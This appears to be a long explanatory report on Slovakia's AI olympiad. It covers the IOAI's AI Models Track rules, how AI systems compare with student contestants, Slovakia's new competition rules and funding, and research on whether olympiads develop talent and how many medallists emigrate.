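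In Slovakia, a student who cheated in the home round would still have had to do well in Košice to qualify for an international contest. The main victim would have been the student who finished 25th and missed the final by one place. Under the Slovak education ministry's rules, later rounds normally take place in person but can move online if necessary. An online national final would be much riskier than an online home round because the final's results decide who represents the country.

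### How the AI Models Track worked

The contest for AI systems, officially "IOAI²: AI Models Track", ran alongside the student rounds in Astana on 4 and 6 August 2026. Companies and university labs could take part remotely. Each could enter up to three systems, no more than one of which could be unavailable to the public. The first entry was free and each additional one cost €25,000, but sponsors of the olympiad got two free.

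An entry was more than a language model. IOAI's *AI Model Track* defines an AI system as a model together with the software that lets it write and run code, and the method for organising its work. The procedure for each contest day was as follows:

1. When the student round begins, IOAI releases its three tasks to the entrants on Kaggle.
2. A human operator starts the system with a short prompt written by IOAI.
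3. The system works alone for six hours, on whatever hardware its organisation provides. If it stops, the operator may enter a standard prompt to continue or restart a failed service, but may not correct anything.
4. The system itself submits code that trains a model, up to 50 times per problem. Kaggle runs the code on a machine with one graphics processor, and each run should take less than 30 minutes.
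5. Within half an hour of the end of the session, the system submits a short technical report on each problem.

The fourth step limits the advantage of a large company. A system could use thousands of processors to plan and test ideas, but the code it submitted had to run on the same modest machine as everyone else's.

IOAI scored each task relative to the best AI result and ranked the systems by percentile, with gold, silver and bronze awards for the best. After the second day, organisations had 48 hours to decide whether to appear under their own name or a pseudonym, but they could not withdraw. To qualify for an award, they had to use their own name and give the jury a confidential record of everything the system had read, written and run.

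IOAI also restricted awards to models that the public can download or use, because the jury had to be able to reproduce their results. A laboratory's unreleased model could therefore come first without winning a medal.

Two parts of this design could make the published ranking less reliable. Companies with poor results could use pseudonyms, so the named entries would look better than the full field. Each organisation could also nominate a jury representative, who could propose decisions about a contest their employer had entered. The IOAI limited this conflict of interest by leaving binding decisions to its scientific committee and board.

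### No results so far

The IOAI's timetable allowed three weeks for submissions after the olympiad and up to three more for the report, the jury's review and the board's approval. That would have put the announcement around 20 September. By early December 2026, no ranking, medal list or final report seems to have appeared.

Even the entrants are unknown. Before registration closed, the IOAI wrote that several major AI laboratories had expressed interest, but it did not name them, and their interest did not commit them to taking part. While the olympiad was under way, The Times of Central Asia described the track as part of the programme but did not name any systems either.

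The announcement may not reveal how the systems compare with the students either. The IOAI planned to release only percentiles for the AI systems, which show their order but not the gaps between their scores. If the best system scores 95 points on a task, the second gets the same percentile whether it scores 94 or 20. The IOAI reserved any comparison with humans for itself and promised it only "in bounded form".

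Points from the two contests would not be comparable anyway, because each contest's scale depends on its best entry. The same program could earn fewer points against stronger competitors. A fair comparison needs the raw results of both the students and the AI systems.

The working conditions differed too. The table uses the Beijing rules for the students, because the equivalent details for Astana are not public.

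| | Students, 2025 | AI systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six hours on each of two days | The same |
| Tasks | Three on the first day, two or three on the second | The six tasks from the student rounds in Astana |
| Hardware for the work | A standard laptop and one type of graphics processor | Anything the organisation provided |
| AI help | GPT-4o-mini | Any model, or several agents at once |
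| Internet | A short list of websites | Apparently open, but entrants had to declare its use |
| Submissions per task | No general limit stated | 50 |

A student has to divide the six hours among the three tasks, while a system with several agents can spend the full six hours on each. It could also use all 150 of its submissions, an average of one every 2.4 minutes, which would leave a student little time to think about each one.

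Many submissions can make a program look better than it is. Suppose 50 programs all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and the score shown during the contest comes from 1,000 examples. By chance, each score will typically be off by about

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

If the errors are independent, the best of the 50 will appear about 2.8 points better than it is. Using separate hidden test data for the final result, as in Beijing, removes this false gain. A system still benefits from trying more ideas and seeing how each one scored.

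### AI systems in similar contests

MLE-Bench, a standard test of AI agents, is similar to an IOAI task. OpenAI built it from 75 Kaggle competitions. According to *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), an agent receives a competition's description and data, prepares the data, chooses and trains a model, and produces a valid set of predictions. The benchmark then applies Kaggle's medal thresholds, which depend on how human entrants did. The easiest tasks would take a person less than two hours, about the time an IOAI contestant has for one problem, and the hardest would take more than ten.

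A medal on MLE-Bench would not be equivalent to one in Astana. The Kaggle competitions it uses are over and many of their solutions are online, so a model may have learned from them in training, whereas the IOAI's tasks were new when the systems received them. But Kaggle entrants usually have weeks or months, which makes the medal thresholds harder to reach than those of a six-hour contest.

Direct comparisons between AI systems and olympiad students come from other subjects. At the 2025 informatics olympiad, an OpenAI system placed sixth when ranked with the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. It had the same five-hour limit and 50-submission cap as the students. About 28 of the 330 contestants would win gold, so sixth place was far above the gold boundary. OpenAI had not trained a model specifically for the contest.

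According to the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each got full marks on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. Contestants in that olympiad do not have a program to test or a live score to improve.

Feedback matters when an AI system competes at programming. Vals AI, a company that tests models, used to give them an interactive grading tool for informatics olympiad problems. In the newer version of its test, a model can run the sample cases and its own tests but must decide when its solution is good enough. Vals AI keeps the earlier results separate. The AI Models Track gave its systems more feedback than the newer Vals AI test does, because they could check their scores after submitting.

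Given these results, the best AI systems of August 2026 would probably have been competitive with the medallists in Astana. The IOAI's tasks require the same kind of programming as the informatics olympiad, and they reward repeated experiments, which a computer can run faster than a student. Anyone can test this inference by trying a current model on the 2026 tasks, which the IOAI lists as published. Comparing the model with the students would also require the students' raw results.

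### What the contests measure

One view is that AI olympiads select students for work that AI can now do. The results in informatics and mathematics support this, as does the IOAI's decision to exclude DeepSeek R1, which would have been unnecessary if the model couldn't do much of the contestants' work. On this view, a medal for training a classifier without a strong assistant is weak evidence of how useful the student would be in a job where everyone has one.

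The other view is that the contests teach students to understand machine learning, which is worth doing whatever AI can do. Schools still teach arithmetic although calculators are faster. People who can't recognize overfitting won't notice when an AI agent produces an overfitted model. The Beijing rules fit this view well. Students could use a small assistant to fix their syntax but had to do most of the thinking themselves, and the ban on automatic tuning had a similar purpose.

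The scoring measures only the result, not how a student reached it. One student may work out why a model fails on dark photographs and correct the cause, while another tries thirty settings and keeps the best. If both programs reach the same accuracy on the hidden data, both students get the same points, although the time limit makes blind trial and error less attractive.

The organisers seem to want to test understanding more. For the 2027 olympiad in Singapore, they invited theoretical tasks, including pen-and-paper ones, and problems that require "first-principles understanding of ML fundamentals". They also asked for "hammer resistance", meaning that a standard method or brute force should not be enough to solve a task.

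AI models already get full marks in mathematics, so pen-and-paper tasks will not make the contest too hard for them. Such tasks make sense only if their purpose is to test what the student understands. They need a supervised room even more than programming tasks do, because a student at home can copy out a chatbot's proof in minutes.

Another criterion for 2027 is that tasks should run in under ten minutes on an older graphics processor, so that students spend their time thinking instead of waiting. This works partly against hammer resistance, because one such machine can then run 36 experiments in a row in six hours, and a hundred machines can run 3,600. Shorter run times therefore let a system with plenty of hardware gain more by testing thousands of ideas.

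A contest could also allow strong AI agents and judge how well people direct them. OpenAI found Parameter Golf useful for spotting talent even though contestants used agents, because the open-ended challenge could reveal "exceptional machine learning taste and persistence". But school students who could pay for the best agents would have an advantage unless the organisers gave everyone the same ones, as the IOAI did with its small model in Beijing.

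The argument about understanding is weakest in the Slovak olympiad's home round. A student who writes an accent-restoring program alone learns a good deal about language models, but one who submits a chatbot's program may get the same score and learn almost nothing. The organisers could check whether finalists understand their home solutions by having each of them, in Košice, change one part and predict the effect before running it. At ten minutes per student, two examiners working separately could see all 24 finalists in two hours.

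## The rules for the competition after its pilot year

In 2026 the Slovak education ministry approved rules that make the OAI a yearly subject olympiad, with a regional round before the national final and a selection camp after it. Under the *Organizačný poriadok súťaže* (NIVAM, 2026), the national institute NIVAM, which receives the DiTEdu grant, replaces the university centre in Košice as organiser.

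The university could not have stayed in charge because the education ministry allows only institutions it founded to run subject olympiads, under its directive on school competitions (Ministerstvo školstva SR, *Smernica č. 19/2024 o súťažiach a predmetových olympiádach*, 2024). Universities can still supply experts, and the final will usually take place at one. The two expert guarantors are the Slovak Informatics Society and AIslovakIA, a national AI platform.

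NIVAM already runs the informatics olympiad. According to NIVAM's *Informácie pre účastníkov celoštátneho kola 41. ročníka Olympiády z informatiky* (2026), teachers entered its finalists through EduPage, an online school system, directly from the regional results list. Teachers will use EduPage for the AI olympiad too. One sentence in the AI rules still refers to taking part in "OI", the abbreviation for the informatics olympiad, so NIVAM probably adapted the rules from an older text.

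### When the rules take effect

The rules contain no start date, but 2026/27 is very likely their first school year. Ministerstvo školstva SR's *Výzva na podávanie žiadostí o schválenie organizačného poriadku súťaže alebo predmetovej olympiády* (2026) invited organisers to submit competition rules between 12 May and 5 June 2026. The OAI rules have a higher file number than the call, with the same ending, which suggests that NIVAM applied through it. The ministry announces its decisions by 31 August, for the school year about to begin. Approval lasts five years, so the rules should be valid until 2031.

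NIVAM sets the dates of the rounds in a yearly calendar rather than in the rules. It also issues yearly guidance on registration, whether each round takes place in person, and exactly how students advance. This guidance is binding on everyone involved.

The final and the camp fit best between March and May, because the ministry pays out money for national finals by 28 February and preparatory work for the IOAI in Singapore begins in June.

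### One student's path

Ema, a fictional student at a vocational school near Žilina, wants to enter the competition. Her scores below are invented, with 100 points available in each round.

Ema's teacher registers her in EduPage, and she solves the first tasks at home or on a school computer. NIVAM calls this stage "home preparation", but it also eliminates students. Ema scores 58. Students normally need half the points to advance, though the national committee sets the exact threshold after marking.

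The regional round takes place in a computer classroom, and Ema sees the tasks only when it begins. She scores 61 and comes second in her region. Reaching the usual minimum, again half the points, does not guarantee a place in the final. NIVAM invites only the best successful solvers from each region, and the rules do not set a number.

Suppose the final has 24 contestants, as it did in the pilot year. The best student scores 76 per cent, the second 72 and the third 68. NIVAM counts the top scorer and everyone with more than 70 per cent as winners, so the first two students are winners. Ema finishes ninth with 55 per cent, which makes her a successful solver but not a winner.

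The best finalists, usually 12 but more if there is a tie, go to the selection camp. Ema does well there and moves up to seventh. The committee chair then proposes the national teams to NIVAM based on the camp and the earlier rounds. If each contest again has four places and the top four go to Singapore, Ema goes to Serbia for EUROAI.

The selection in the pilot year was shorter, and UPJŠ did not mention a camp between the final and the international contests.

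| | Pilot year | Rules approved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | NCDTV | NIVAM |
| Stages before the final | Home round | Home preparation and regional round |
| Online teaching | 96 hours planned | Number of hours not fixed |
| Choice of national teams | Eight students from the final | Camp for usually 12 or more, then selection |
| Main source of money | DiTEdu | Ministry budget |

Fixed percentage thresholds can be awkward when the tasks are hard. The winner in Cluj-Napoca scored 53.8 per cent and the winner in Astana 71.4 per cent. A Slovak final with similar scores would have only one winner and perhaps very few students with half the points. In exceptional cases, the committee can change the threshold for a successful solver after the final so that about half of the contestants reach it. With 24 finalists, that would be 12 students, the usual size of the camp.

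### Two types of task

NIVAM divides the tasks into theoretical and practical ones, but the names are misleading. In a theoretical task, students improve an AI model or train a new one. In a practical task, they use existing AI tools for something creative. Students must submit a program for both types.

A theoretical task might be to train a classifier to tell oak leaves from beech leaves. A jury of several people can consider how well a student built the model, as well as its score, and point out mistakes. A practical task might be to write a program that uses an existing image generator to illustrate a folk tale and keeps the main character looking the same in every picture.

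This division resembles the two rounds of the 2024 IOAI in Burgas. The IOAI has since dropped the creative round from its medal contest, so a student who is strong mainly in practical tasks could do well in Slovakia but be poorly prepared for the IOAI in Singapore. The IOAI has also invited pen-and-paper tasks for 2027. Neither Slovak task type includes these, but the camp could cover them.

A computer marks some of the programs by running them on test data, and the jury is not allowed to change the programs. A student with a good model could therefore lose every point because the program looks for a file under the wrong name. Jury marking is more forgiving, but it takes longer and depends more on who does it. Each task has its own marking criteria, which students have the right to know in advance.

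### Three days to complain

A student who disagrees with a result has three working days from the publication of the results to complain in writing. If they are published on a Thursday, the deadline is the following Tuesday. The complaint goes to NIVAM and to the chair of the regional or national committee responsible for the round.

Three days is enough time to report a technical fault but leaves little time to rerun a model and compare its score. NIVAM sets no deadline for a reply, and the chair who receives the complaint also decides disputed cases. But the committees must keep the marked work for a year, so they can check it later.

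NIVAM also has to publish the results on the electronic platform and its own website. Outsiders should then be able to see how close the ninth-placed student came to the eighth, which they couldn't in the pilot year.

### Who pays for each round

| Stage | Who organises it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Home preparation | Schools and NIVAM | The olympiad's budget pays task authors, and the national committee provides the platform |
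| Regional round | Regional school offices | The regional offices, with ministry money, while the olympiad's budget pays task authors |
| National final | NIVAM | The ministry, through a contract with NIVAM |
| Camp and international contests | NIVAM and the national committee | The olympiad's budget |

The main change is that the olympiad no longer depends on DiTEdu, a temporary project. In the first year, the education ministry (Ministerstvo školstva SR) can pay for the final up to the amount in NIVAM's application. After that, NIVAM must submit a new budget by 30 June each year. The ministry funds camps and trips abroad only as far as its budget allows.

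The ministry can also cancel the rules if NIVAM does not follow them, if it sends students to an international contest without holding a national final, or if fewer than half of the eligible schools enter a competition's district rounds. The last ground should not apply to the OAI, which has no district rounds. Getting half of the eligible schools to enter would have been very hard in the pilot year, when just over 200 students took part.

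### What regional rounds and a camp may improve

Under the new system, students with average results can advance from the home tasks to a regional round, which they could not do in the pilot. Reaching this round is an achievement in itself, and students from eastern Slovakia can compete without crossing the country. The organisers can also test students under supervision before the final, which makes it harder to advance with a chatbot's work.

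The regional round won't help if students still give up during home preparation. In the pilot, 37 students completed the home round, which would have meant an average of fewer than five contestants in each of Slovakia's eight regional rounds. NIVAM allows neighbouring regions to hold a joint round if they rank their students separately.

Choosing finalists by region also has a drawback, because it might leave out a student good enough for the national team. A quota of three students per region would spread the places fairly across the country, but the fourth-best student in a strong region might miss the final with 75 points while someone from a weaker region qualified with 52. NIVAM can avoid this by reserving a few places for the highest scores nationwide.

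The camp should make the final selection more reliable, because one bad morning matters less. Suppose one student is really 5 points better than another, and luck typically shifts each student's score by 10 points either way. In a single contest, the weaker student finishes ahead about 36 per cent of the time. Averaging two equally reliable contests reduces this to 31 per cent, and averaging three reduces it to 27 per cent. The gain is modest and depends on how the committee weights the rounds, which the rules do not specify.

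A camp can also fill gaps in the students' knowledge, for example in reinforcement learning. With only 12 students, instructors can find out what each one needs to learn.

### What schools and regional offices have to do

Each participating school needs a teacher who registers students, guides them through the home tasks and helps them submit their work. A student without a willing teacher may have the same problem as in the pilot year. The general rules no longer require the teacher to take a long course, so some teachers will know little about the subject. NIVAM promises online teaching for students but does not specify its length, and says only that the olympiad may include lectures and seminars for teachers.

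Ministerstvo školstva SR requires headteachers to take this work into account when they evaluate teachers, and headteachers may add a financial reward. Schools can also earn money from results in subject olympiads on the ministry's funding list. First place in the national final is worth five points, second place four and third place three, and the ministry divides a yearly sum according to the points. It publishes the list by 15 June for the next school year, so the OAI may have come too late for the 2026/27 list.

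The regional offices have more to organise. Each has to find a host for its round, sign a contract, pay the host and check the accounts afterwards. The host needs a computer classroom with a good internet connection. NIVAM does not require graphics processors, so the regional tasks will have to be small enough for school computers or run on an online service such as Google Colab. Since students may not see the tasks in advance, the regions have to start at the same time or use different tasks.

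Experts may be harder to find than rooms. Each region needs a committee whose members have at least a year's experience in the field, and the directive gives them no right to payment. NIVAM could still pay them, since the 2026 call allows organisers to use the competition's budget for this.

NIVAM wants the national committee to include the chairs of all the regional committees, the head of the task authors and representatives of the guarantors. With eight regions and two expert guarantors, that makes at least 11 people, but the ministry's directive allows only ten. Someone would have to fill two roles, or some regions would have to share a committee.

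### How Poland selects its team

Poland's contest also starts with a remote round and continues with regional ones, but four universities organise it together, according to the University of Wrocław's *3rd Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*. In March 2026 they hosted 138 students in Kraków, Poznań, Warsaw and Wrocław. Students competed from 9:00 to 16:00 on both Saturday and Sunday, with lectures and tours on the Saturday afternoon.

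The Polish regional stage therefore lasted a day longer than the final of the Slovak pilot. Students did not miss school, and scientists who could write and check the tasks were already on site. Slovakia's system should reach schools far from a university more easily, but its regional offices will have to bring in this expertise.

Another difference is local preparation. UAM, the university in Poznań, runs a study group for the Polish AI olympiad from October 2026 to April 2027 (UAM, 2026). A Slovak university could run a similar group in addition to NIVAM's online teaching. All eight Polish students in Astana won medals, but this is weak evidence for Poland's selection system, because Poland is much larger than Slovakia and has more experience of the contest.

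Under Magyar MI Diákolimpia's *Nyári Válogató*, Hungary will hold three rounds in 2027 to select one group of four contestants and two reserves for both the IOAI and EUROAI. By contrast, NIVAM's rules would let Slovakia choose different students for each contest.

### A category for primary schools

NIVAM plans to add category B for primary-school pupils starting in the 2027/28 school year. Primary schools in Slovakia run to the ninth year. The category will have home preparation and a regional round but no national final, camp or international contest. Under the ministry's directive, it can also be entered by pupils in the first four years of an eight-year gymnázium, who are the same age as older primary-school pupils.

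NIVAM gives no reason for ending category B at the regional round. Doing so saves the cost of a second final and lets younger pupils take part without long journeys. But a very good 14-year-old cannot advance any further in the category, and the pupil's school cannot earn the funding points that depend on a national result.

The rules do not describe easier tasks for this category. As written, they would require its pupils to submit programs too, which could exclude many beginners. The national committee can still set simpler problems, such as sorting a small collection of pictures with a ready-made model, and it sets a separate pass mark for each category.

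The regional offices would have to organise a second contest only a year after their first. Secondary schools will be busy then too, because the Ministry of Education plans for them to adopt new curricula with AI topics from September 2027. The new lessons could eventually make home preparation easier, but the first pupils in category B will mostly have to rely on what their primary-school teachers already know.

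## Whether olympiads develop talent as the organisers intend

UPJŠ intended the OAI to develop talent and to draw young people into informatics degrees and scientific careers. The OAI's students were still at school in the spring of 2026, so it is too early to test whether it achieves these aims. The best evidence comes from older olympiads, especially the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

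### What an olympiad score predicts

In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Agarwal and Gaule followed all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. They matched each person's score, from 0 to 42 points, to a database of mathematics doctorates and to records of publications and citations up to 2015. They measured how later careers varied with the score, allowing for differences between countries and olympiad years.

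About 22 per cent of the participants earned a doctorate in mathematics. Each extra point at the olympiad was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. A student with 26 points was therefore about ten percentage points more likely to earn a doctorate than one with the average score of 16. Points on the hardest problems were stronger predictors than points on the easier ones.

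A gold medallist was also fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading departments. The multiple is uncertain because only about nine of the participants, or 0.2 per cent, won the prize.

In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) extended the work to five subjects by tracing the top 100 scorers at each olympiad in 2000.

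| Olympiad | Top scorers who took a doctorate |
|---|---|
| Physics | 66% |
| Chemistry | 66% |
| Mathematics | 65% |
| Biology | 48% |
| Informatics | 46% |

All of these shares are far above the roughly 1 per cent in the general population of rich countries, but informatics, the subject closest to the AI contests, has the lowest share. One likely reason is that software companies hire strong programmers without a doctorate. The OAI could therefore do well at leading students into informatics but less well at leading them into science.

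The same researchers found that olympiad participants won 5 per cent of major science prizes between 2010 and 2023, and that most of these winners came from mathematics. A later version, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025), put the medallists' share of the most prestigious prizes at 10 per cent. The share probably depends a good deal on which prizes one counts.

### Equal scores, unequal careers

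Agarwal and Gaule also compared participants from richer and poorer countries who had the same IMO score. The table shows how far each group fell behind participants from high-income countries, using the World Bank's income categories for 2000.

| Country group | Chance of a mathematics doctorate | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | −15 percentage points | −34% | −56% |
| Lower middle income | −10 percentage points | −19% | −32% |
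| Upper middle income | −4 percentage points | −8% | −17% |

The percentages for the poorest group are slightly too large because they come from a model that uses logarithms. An exact conversion gives about 29 per cent fewer publications and 43 per cent fewer citations, which is still a wide gap between people who solved equally many problems as teenagers.

The cause is less certain. Poorer countries have weaker universities, and a talented graduate there may need a job that pays better than research. Students might also train harder for the contest in countries where a medal helps them get into university, in which case their scores would overstate their ability compared with students elsewhere who scored the same. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

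Slovakia was an upper-middle-income country in 2000, so the smallest gap applies to it. Even that gap may not be a loss to science, because medallists from upper-middle-income countries were 8 percentage points more likely than those from rich countries to work at a university in a subject other than mathematics. Some had probably moved into fields such as computer science, where the database of mathematics papers would miss much of their work.

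### Finding able students and making them abler

A high score could predict a research career because the contest measures an ability that the student already had. In that case the olympiad is good at finding talent but does not develop it. To show that olympiads develop talent, researchers would have to compare participants with equally able students who never took part. No such study of olympiads seems to exist, and Agarwal and colleagues leave the question of cause open.

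Medal boundaries offer a partial test, because students just above and just below one are almost equally good but receive different awards. If medals themselves launched careers, the students just above should do better later. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that a better medal made a doctorate more likely. By contrast, Moreira's study of Brazil's mathematics olympiad found that an honourable mention raised the confidence of both the winners and their schoolmates. Neither result measures the effect of the months of preparation, which are the part of an olympiad most likely to teach students something.

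In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) tested the effect of preparation experimentally. They recruited 620 students from 44 countries through national olympiad organisations and randomly offered half of them an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting, with a weekly 90-minute live lesson and marked homework. The other half received the course textbook and a study plan. About 20 weeks after the start, both groups could sit the same exam.

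Students who had been offered the course scored 0.165 standard deviations higher on average. If scores follow a bell curve, this would lift a student from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. However, roughly half of those offered the course did a week's work or less, and only 15 per cent stayed active throughout.

To estimate what the course did for students who worked at it, the researchers divided the effect of the offer by the extra time it produced:

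effect per month = effect of the offer / extra months of work ≈ 0.165 / 1.05 ≈ 0.157

Over the whole course this adds up to about 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the 75th percentile. The calculation assumes that every month helps equally. Students who gave up early might also have gained less than the others if they had stayed.

Thirty-nine of the 620 later competed at the IMO. Of these, students with access to the course scored 2.83 points more on combinatorics problems than the others, who averaged 5.96, but did no better on other topics. This fits the idea that the course taught them something specific, though 39 students is a very small sample.

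Another reason for caution is that about 40 per cent of the students skipped the final exam, and the researchers gave them a score of zero. The estimate remained positive under other assumptions, but it narrowly lost statistical significance when they gave the missing students a high score. The researchers had also co-founded the charity that ran the trial, although they registered their plans in advance.

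The experiment supports the OAI's claim that preparation can develop talent, at least for students who keep going. UPJŠ planned 96 hours of lessons, compared with 27 hours of live teaching in the trial. But most entrants to the pilot never finished the home round, and the trial suggests that it is hard to predict who will. Test scores, age, family background and other characteristics together explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in how long students stayed active. The researchers suggest admitting many students at first, then investing more in those who persist. Slovakia's new sequence of home preparation, regional round and camp could work this way if the early stages include real teaching.

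### Who takes part

UPJŠ did not publish the share of girls among the entrants or finalists, or how the students were spread across schools and regions.

Girls are a small minority in comparable contests, and women made up 10 per cent of participants at the 2018 IMO (Agarwal and Gaule). At that rate, a Slovak final with 24 students would include two or three girls. In the 2026 training experiment, 23 per cent of the students were female, so the share can be higher in a programme that recruits below international-team level. Among students with access to the course, girls stayed active for 0.43 months less than boys with similar test scores and backgrounds. That is a large difference when the average was about one month, and the researchers did not establish its cause.

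Agarwal and colleagues mention girls-only contests, such as the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, as one remedy. They also point out that some able students dislike competing. An olympiad will miss these students whatever its rules, so it should not be the only route to advanced teaching.

About half of the students in the experiment lived in their country's capital. Access to the course raised exam results by 0.269 standard deviations in capitals and 0.048 elsewhere, but chance could explain that difference. The course also seemed to help students with above-average starting scores more than the rest, though this evidence was weak too. Agarwal and Gaule had expected online lessons to help most where local training was poor, but found no sign of this.

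Online lessons alone are therefore probably not enough to give a student in a small Slovak town the same chance as one at a strong school in Bratislava. The student may need a teacher or a local study group to keep working. About 18 million pupils enter the first stage of Brazil's mathematics olympiad for public schools, which shows how many students a contest can include at the start.

### The AI bronze among 51 medals

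Slovakia's other olympiads also draw their medallists from a small number of schools. Slovak students won 51 medals at 16 international competitions in the 2025/26 school year, according to *Slovak Students Win 51 Medals at International Competitions*, a report by the public broadcaster STVR. The education minister honoured 44 of the students, who came from only 19 schools. Those schools may teach unusually well, or able children may choose them, but a list of medallists can't show which.

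| Medal | All 16 competitions | AI olympiad in Astana |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 6 | 0 |
| Silver | 20 | 0 |
| Bronze | 25 | 1 |

STVR mentioned the bronze from Astana but not the one from Cluj-Napoca, so it is unclear whether the total includes both. Either way, AI accounted for at most 4 per cent of the medals. In mathematics, all six Slovak team members at the IMO won medals, two of them gold, which Slovakia had never done before in a single year. The mathematics team could build on decades of experience, while the AI teams had one school year to prepare.

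### Where the best students go

A medal can also help a student leave the country. Some British and American universities consider competition results when they admit foreign applicants, as Agarwal and Gaule noted in their 2026 study.

Slovak school leavers already go abroad in unusually large numbers. In *Slovakia is facing one of the highest brain drain rates globally*, Dohnal reported figures from the Institute for Education Policy, the education ministry's analytical unit. Of the school leavers who went on to university in 2022, 17 per cent went abroad, and the share has since risen to 20 per cent. Among the top school leavers in mathematics, the share was 61 per cent, up from 46 per cent in 2016. If the eight students who qualified for the AI contests went abroad at that rate, about five would leave.

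An analysis by the Slovak Ministry of Education likewise concluded that students with better results go abroad more often, as do those from better-off families. Marek Števček, the rector of Comenius University, disputes that the best school leavers are the ones who go, according to Teraz.sk's *M. Števček* (2026). He is right that many good students stay, since even in mathematics 39 per cent of the top group did, but the ministry found that strong students are more likely to leave than weaker ones.

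No public record seems to show where Slovakia's olympiad medallists study or work. In Vietnam, 146 of 220 medallists at regional and international olympiads between 2016 and 2024 (66 per cent) chose to study abroad, and most of them stayed there to work, according to The Vietnamese's *Brain Drain or Loss of Faith?* (2025). The share is close to the Slovak figure for mathematics, although Vietnam is a much poorer country and its students travel much further.

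### More researchers, but not in Slovakia

An olympiad can lead more students into research without increasing the number of researchers in its own country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 finalists would have become researchers without an olympiad, half of them in Slovakia. The olympiad persuades ten more to take up research, but it also helps more of them into foreign universities. Slovakia still has 20 researchers, while the number abroad rises from 20 to 30. The organisers would therefore need to know where former contestants work as well as what they do.

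Jobs in Slovakia matter at least as much as the contest. In *Zámer národného projektu*, its plan for a €6 million AI centre, the Technical University of Košice warned that qualified students and experts would continue to leave and that AI careers in Slovakia had little appeal. Only about 11 per cent of Slovak companies used AI in 2024. A graduate who wants to train large models may find few places in the country to do it.

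Emigration can benefit science as a whole. In *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Gaulé and Smith (2021) found that IMO medallists who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved to other countries, after accounting for their ability as teenagers. Part of this difference may reflect whom American universities choose to admit. Still, a Slovak student may well do better research abroad than at home.

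Some of those who leave will return, perhaps with skills they could not have acquired in Slovakia. In the example, if 30 per cent of the researchers abroad came back, Slovakia would end up with 29 researchers if it held the olympiad and 26 if it did not. Almost 27,000 people returned to Slovakia in 2024 and fewer than 20,000 left, according to preliminary data in HNonline.sk's *Zo Slovenska odchádzalo v roku 2023 menej ľudí* (2026). These figures are encouraging, but they cover the whole population and don't show how many scientists returned.

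The evidence on graduates is less hopeful. Slovaks make up 40 per cent of all foreign students in Czechia and few of them go home, according to *Vzdělaní, úspěšní a drazí*, an article in the Czech business daily e15. The Slovak government acknowledges in its white paper *Magnet pre talent* that some people return only for a while and that young researchers are leaving at an ever earlier age. The paper also describes many Slovaks abroad as undecided about returning, so better conditions at home might still persuade them.

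Former contestants who live abroad can still be useful to Slovakia. A doctoral student in Prague or Zurich could write tasks for the national final, teach online at the selection camp or publish with colleagues in Košice. No one knows how often Slovak medallists in other subjects do this. NIVAM could track it for the OAI at little cost by asking each year's finalists for permission to contact them five and ten years later.
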